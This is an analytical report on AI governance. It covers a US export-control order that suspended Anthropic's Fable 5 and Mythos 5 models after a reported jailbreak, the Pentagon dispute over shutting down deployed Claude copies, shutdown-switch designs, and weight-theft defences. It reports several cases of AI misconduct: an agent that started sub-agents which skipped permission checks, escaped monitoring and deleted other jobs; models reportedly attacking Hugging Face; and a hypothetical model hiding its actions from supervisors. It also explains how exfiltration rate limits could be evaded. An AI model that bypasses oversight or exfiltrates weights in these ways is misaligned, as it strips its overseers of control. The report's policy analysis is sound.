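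Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its partners. The company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that one of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

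Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could find without any jailbreak. After more than two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious output in Amazon's report. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and had heard no objection.

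Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but some outside evidence supports its account. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some officials involved later considered the report misleading. HealSecurity noted in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against Anthropic's account. From what is known, this jailbreak does not seem to have justified an emergency withdrawal.

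The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is one the company considered too dangerous for general release. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that a government could apply. It could ask whether a model adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, which is the test Anthropic's argument assumes. Or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second test is easier to administer and would cover many more models. The government has not published either as its standard.

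The two sides settled without resolving this. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

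### Whether export law covered the order

The order was an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

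Lutnick cited two authorities:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

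Both are open to challenge. Four members of the House, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires. In the letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. Five weeks later, Lieu and Obernolte were sponsoring rival bills that would give emergency orders a statutory basis.

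The problem with the second authority is its scope. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but that there is no known precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that ground. Commerce could answer that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent can open an account in Portugal under a false name. A court might accept that argument for Mythos 5, though it would considerably stretch a rule about specific countries.

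Then there is the question of what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Rozenshtein distinguished three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

| Object of control | Who loses access | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who would receive the file, including some of the developer's staff | Good, because a file changes hands |
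| Certain outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if the output is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Weak, because the user receives neither weights nor source code |

Lutnick's order was of the third kind. For people inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer from Toronto opens the weights file in San Francisco, Anthropic has probably exported something to Canada. It is much less clear that Anthropic releases any technology when the same engineer types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

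BIS's past positions count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely "potential" access to technology is not a release of that technology.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil a hosted model into one of its own. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a conversation with a model should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. The essay also rejects the argument from outputs, because Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not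 mention particular answers.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, as Crowell & Moring (2026) explained. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt.

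In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it covers chips and servers. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the requirement applies to the hardware, BIS did not have to decide whether answering a prompt is an export.

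Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground". That seems right for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected. The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights, but they were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

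Commerce had already restricted the export of weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries. It did not control published weights or, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The EU's Code of Practice similarly exempts those weaker closed models from its security commitments.

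The rule never had any practical effect, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to repeal it. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review are therefore not quite accurate in describing it as rescinded. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue exports made while this one was not enforcing the rule.

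Enforcing the rule would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted in June, because it would have left every customer's account open.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

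Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed. An emergency order can easily end before a court rules on it. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. Commerce asserted for less than three weeks that the deemed-export rule covers models in the cloud, then lifted the controls before that theory could be tested in court. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, therefore overstates the outcome in writing that the episode formally confirmed the theory.

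### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. But a reviewer at ServeTheHome described a software project that stopped halfway because the older Opus models were much less accurate at the work. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. Nobody seems to have reported an injury.

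Anthropic could limit the disruption because it had other models running, an option that a developer with only one good model would not have had. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening if their software allowed it, roughly the fallback O'Brien and colleagues had recommended in 2023.

The restored model also behaved differently, because the new classifier misclassifies more harmless coding requests as attacks and passes them to Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested products on the June 9 version had to test them again. McCann quotes a company founder who advises businesses to write a second model into their contracts.

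Users of Mythos 5 were defending important systems, and for two weeks they could not use it to look for flaws. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it may have left some hospitals and banks slightly easier to attack.

Foreign politicians mostly saw a warning about dependence on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Jordan Bardella, another French politician, urged support for the French developer Mistral. A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty. Christakis shares some of this concern but points out that Americans lost access to the models too and that refusing to use such tools would only weaken Europe's defenders.

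On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused the government, though no statute required it to limit the release.

### If the weights had been public

Suppose Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9 instead of hosting the model. A one-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K2, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download would take:

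8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Lutnick's letter came three days after the launch. By then, people in many countries would have had copies that Anthropic could not switch off.

If Anthropic had offered the model for download, the government might have struggled even to have the download page taken down. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, this exemption gave Anthropic a plausible defence even for the hosted model. The defence would have been much stronger for a file that anyone could download.

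The remedy that ended the dispute would also have failed on downloaded copies. Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model on its servers, so it could add a better one and protect every user at once. Someone who had downloaded a copy of Fable 5 could have run it without the classifiers. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, that person would have had something close to Mythos 5 without needing a jailbreak.

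But foreign hospitals and companies that had downloaded Fable 5 and had the hardware to run it could have kept using it after June 12, which is roughly what the European politicians were asking for.

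## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The US military runs copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly on the grounds that it might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. A shutdown law might require Anthropic to have that ability, but the Pentagon objected to the idea that the company could interfere at all.

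### How the copies got there

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. These facts come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August 27 decision in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic.

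Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic cannot patch the model once it is installed, so any change requires training a new model, which has to pass the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Anthropic also cannot see what the military does with Claude. The public version has safeguards that check activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

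The remaining limit was a usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic can influence Claude's behavior before delivery because it trains the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later brought this up repeatedly, though nothing in the record suggested malice or even carelessness. The episode shows that a developer's earlier choices can interrupt a customer's work without any remote switch.

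### From a contract dispute to a security designation

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to change its mind.

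It did not. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Formal notice arrived on March 4. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that allow it to exclude risky suppliers, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

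The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Later, in June, Anthropic withdrew its hosted Fable 5 model in five hours. The Pentagon could presumably have stopped its own copies of Claude as quickly, but it needed time to replace the systems that depended on them.

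### Could Anthropic have turned Claude off?

The government's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

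Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Ramasamy is not a neutral witness, but the Pentagon controls access to its classified networks and should know whether an outside company can get into them, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic could. Lin treated Ramasamy's claim as undisputed.

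Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". But the idea of a sudden shutdown persisted outside the California case, and in May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the Pentagon as fearing that Anthropic might shut Claude off at any time.

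The revised theory was that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. The Pentagon called this "model poisoning". It is a more serious argument, because a developer undoubtedly shapes its model during training and a customer may not find everything in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000 and testers try 10,000 prompts at random. The chance that they miss the fault is:

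(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90, or about 90%

Real testers would do better by focusing on the situations that worry them most, but they would still have to guess what triggers the fault. At a hearing, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

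This is equally true of other developers' models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. It therefore had to show that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors. It pointed to the company's public criticism and to an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor questioning the Pentagon's use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

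Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. He was referring to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, but Anthropic could only have refused permission, and the model would have kept running. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* recounts that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, stated under oath that the company had offered a clause disclaiming "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

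The government's behaviour further weakens its case, because officials who expected sabotage would probably not have been so keen to buy more from Anthropic. Shortly before Hegseth signed the designation, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after he signed it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's Mythos model.

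### Two rulings on control

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first statute, section 3252 of Title 10. That law concerns the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. Many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, but Lin found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

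The government won the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, posed a national security risk that the Act covers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon had by then moved to arguing that the company can "make modifications before the deployment of each new version".

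That argument requires only that Anthropic can influence the next version, not that it has any access to a deployed copy. Katsas and Rao gave the government much more latitude than Lin did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be the Secretary's responsibility.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on the main question.

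On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny, it argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also repeated that the Pentagon's original memorandum was wrong about access to deployed models. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. Until a higher court intervenes, both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, and the Pentagon can keep Claude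 out of its systems under the 2018 Act.

### When the law wants a switch and the customer does not

No American law yet requires Anthropic to be able to stop the Pentagon's copies of Claude. SB 1047 would have covered only copies "controlled by a developer", and Anthropic does not control these in any practical sense. But a court might read H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, as covering copies that customers run. Anthropic would then have to build a remote switch into the Pentagon's copies or stop supplying them.

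If Claude Gov had contained such a switch, Michael's original accusation would have been partly right, because Anthropic could have disabled Claude during an operation. Anthropic's best evidence in court was that it lacked the capability that a broad shutdown law would require. On Lin's reading, a switch might still not count as sabotage if the supplier openly disclosed it, but the D.C. Circuit's more deferential approach would make it very easy for the Pentagon to treat the switch as a risk.

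The military would have reasons to refuse a remote off switch even from a supplier it trusted completely. An enemy who stole the developer's credentials could turn the model off in wartime. The shutdown signal would also have to enter a classified network, which is designed to keep outside connections out. The developer could instead make the copy stop unless somebody renewed it regularly, but then a missed renewal could disable it when the military most needed it.

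Copies in customers' hands still need shutdown arrangements. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a version of Claude Gov sometimes hides its actions from the people supervising it. Anthropic can warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the faulty model will keep running if the officials in charge ignore the warning because they are busy with a war.

### Possible ways out

Lawmakers could give the duty to whoever is able to carry it out, or they could have the parties share the switch. The choice determines who can stop the model alone:

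| Arrangement | Can the customer stop it alone? | Can the developer stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer holds the switch | Yes | No |
| Both must agree to a shutdown | No | No |
| Either may order a shutdown | Yes | Yes |

**Making the customer responsible for shutdown** is the most natural solution, because the customer or its cloud provider can already stop the machines. The law could require the customer to know where every instance runs, rehearse a shutdown and name someone with authority to order one. The developer would have to report serious faults promptly and explain how to shut the model down safely. This would deal fairly well with accidents, since the customer doesn't want a malfunctioning model either, but it would do nothing to stop the customer from deliberately misusing the model.

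Requiring both parties to agree to a shutdown is worse than leaving the switch with the Pentagon. It would protect the Pentagon from a unilateral shutdown by Anthropic, but it would also forbid the Pentagon to stop a dangerous model until Anthropic consented, though in an emergency the staff would presumably cut the power anyway.

Joint approval makes much more sense for installing a new version. Anthropic has to supply the model and the Pentagon has to approve it, so neither can replace the current version alone. The process already works roughly this way, and it addresses the government's fear of poisoned updates to the extent that testing can catch them.

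A second key could also be useful if somebody else in government held it. For example, Congress could let an official outside the military chain of command order a shutdown after a warning from the developer. Anthropic could not interrupt an operation itself, and the people running it would no longer be the only ones able to stop it. The Pentagon would probably resist this too, though it could not object that a private company held a veto.

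The simplest option is to exempt government use, as SB 1047 would have done where its duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract. An exemption would spare the developer from choosing between breaking the law and losing the customer. However, the military may use AI for very dangerous work, including offensive cyber operations, so a blanket exemption would remove the duty where a failure could do great harm. Congress could instead exempt the developer from the duty to stop government copies and place an equivalent duty on the agency that runs them.

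None of these arrangements lets the developer stop only misuse. If Anthropic can turn off a copy because the Pentagon is using it for illegal surveillance, it can also turn it off because it dislikes a lawful operation. A contract can permit the first kind of shutdown and prohibit the second, but Anthropic would still have the technical ability to do both.

### Companies and foreign governments

A bank that runs a model on its own servers shares some of the Pentagon's worries. It may not want a supplier's mistake or a billing dispute to stop its fraud checks. But regulators could require the bank to keep a working shutdown switch, and they could inspect that switch. For most private customers, a switch they control, combined with outside supervision, is probably good enough.

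Foreign governments have a harder problem, because the developer's own government may be able to order the developer to use the switch. The June 2026 order that cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed this risk. A French ministry that bought a copy with a remote switch would have to trust both Anthropic and every future US administration. If France controlled the switch instead, the ministry would avoid this problem, but the US government would have no quick way to stop the copy.

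If lawmakers insist on remote switches, some of these buyers will choose open-weight models, which they can download without negotiating. The developer would then have no contract with them and might not know they exist. A strict duty could therefore leave more copies outside anyone's control than one that let customers hold the switches. Encrypted deployment may be a compromise for some customers, but it would give the developer some of the power that the Pentagon objected to.

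### What usage terms can do without a switch

The Pentagon fought hard to remove Anthropic's usage policy. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce the policy, so it had no such control in practice, but the terms still mattered because large organisations usually try to obey their contracts. A Pentagon lawyer who sees a prohibition on autonomous warfare may advise against a project long before anyone runs the model.

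Licence terms are much weaker against a customer that is willing to break them. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it would have to learn of a breach from an employee, a contractor or the press, and the evidence would often be secret. Even if Anthropic proved a breach and ended the licence, the Pentagon's copy of Claude would keep running until the Pentagon shut it down.

The developer's remaining leverage is its control over the next model. An installed copy does not improve, so it soon falls behind newer models. A developer that refuses to supply a successor cannot stop the old copy, but it can make relying on that copy a growing disadvantage. The Pentagon was under this pressure by May 2026, when Axios reported that the administration was defending its designation of Anthropic in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. This leverage works slowly, and it disappears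 if a competitor offers an equally good model on easier terms. At their meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

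## Protecting model weights from theft

Nobody can order an unknown thief to switch a model off, so the best way to deal with stolen copies is to prevent the theft. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protection and the EU requires "adequate" protection, but neither defines its term. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is more precise. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND considered the top level impossible to reach in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic's security standard still excluded the most capable state attackers from the threats it covered.

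### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize.

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

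| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult, two independent layers of security |
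| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The same country could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations that matter most to it.

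Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file, so from SL3 upwards they use an interface that takes questions and returns answers. The company also vets its suppliers, watches for employees who abuse their access, and hires outside experts to attack its defences. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company could guard its main copy well and still lose the model through a forgotten backup. Copies held by cloud partners and customers need protection too.

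The layers matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. If the chance of getting through each of four layers were 10%, and the layers were truly independent, the chance of getting through all four would be:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Real layers are rarely so independent, since one administrator may hold the keys to several.

RAND judged SL5 out of reach mainly because a hosted model has to answer users over the internet. RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined state. Reaching SL5 would take new hardware and probably help from national security agencies.

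The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the two highest levels, which are therefore informed guesses. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority.

Engineers have since begun to work out what SL5 would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a technical standard, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility with one-way data links, limited connectivity and fixed software. Neither shows that a working SL5 data centre exists.

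### Which attackers Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic introduced its current security standard, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard should stop most attempts at theft by activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, as well as broad, untargeted attacks by states. It is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

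The company added more than 100 controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls.

ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important way, despite the similar name. SL3 should stop insiders, but ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic defines these as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it, which makes them the employees best placed to steal a model.

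Anthropic added this exclusion in the same month that it launched ASL-3. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. That may be right, but one employee who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

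The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. In its separate plans for its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons risk, and a programme of security research and closer internal monitoring for automated research. It does not promise SL4 for either.

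GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy was stricter and committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. This argument is weaker for theft than for other risks. If a rival or a hostile state can steal Anthropic's best model, Anthropic's progress also speeds up the thief's, so rushing ahead with inadequate security may not preserve much of a lead.

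A year after ASL-3 began, the standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. A company is not the best judge of its competitors' security, but this claim agrees with what RAND's experts said. Anthropic listed ten main controls and redacted its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

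The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2.

### How long a theft takes

Because a frontier model is such a large file, a developer can make it slow to steal. It does this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Without a strict limit, a one-terabyte model could leave over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in:

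8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The extra time helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it. Thirteen minutes is barely enough for an engineer to read an alert and work out what it means. Over eleven days, the security team has many chances to spot the unusual traffic, and a thief who is cut off halfway has an incomplete file that is probably of little use.

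Even eleven days may not be very long. If the reported dates are right, OpenAI took at least nine days to notice that its models were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. In nine days at one megabyte per second, a thief could copy:

9 days × 86,400 seconds × 1 megabyte per second = 777,600 megabytes, or about 78% of a terabyte

A company that slow would have stopped the theft, but without much time to spare.

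In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits on outgoing data as preliminary. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, and said introducing them had already forced it to learn how data left its systems. By August 2026, its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

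The calculation depends on the size of the file. At one megabyte per second, a version stored at half a byte per parameter would take 5.8 days to copy out, and a model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take 32 days. The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to all outgoing traffic combined. If a developer instead allowed each of 20 machines one megabyte per second, together they could send out a terabyte in about 14 hours.

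A more basic difficulty is that a hosted model has to send answers to its users. Suppose 10,000 people are using it at once, and each receives 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes per second

The answers alone would need twice the limit. The developer also sometimes has to send the weights to new data centres, which requires an exception that somebody could abuse. These problems help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

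A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building or stealing another copy from a partner's less secure network. An intruder with enough control might also raise the limit, which is a good reason to build it into hardware, as RAND recommends starting at SL4.

Delaying a theft also doesn't help if nobody is watching for it. rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion, a clue they would not have had if an agent had quietly copied a file instead.

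### Unauthorised use of restricted models

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were misusing its models. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply human feedback for training, had exploited a flaw in a data platform to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Nobody took weights or customer data.

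According to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview. This may well be the same incident, though neither account confirms it. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that if a random online group could get in, China had already done so. That is possible, but the group's success shows only that the access controls were weak, not who else had got past them.

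Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Its detection was much weaker, since it relied on a tip from outside. At one megabyte per second, someone could copy a terabyte in two weeks.

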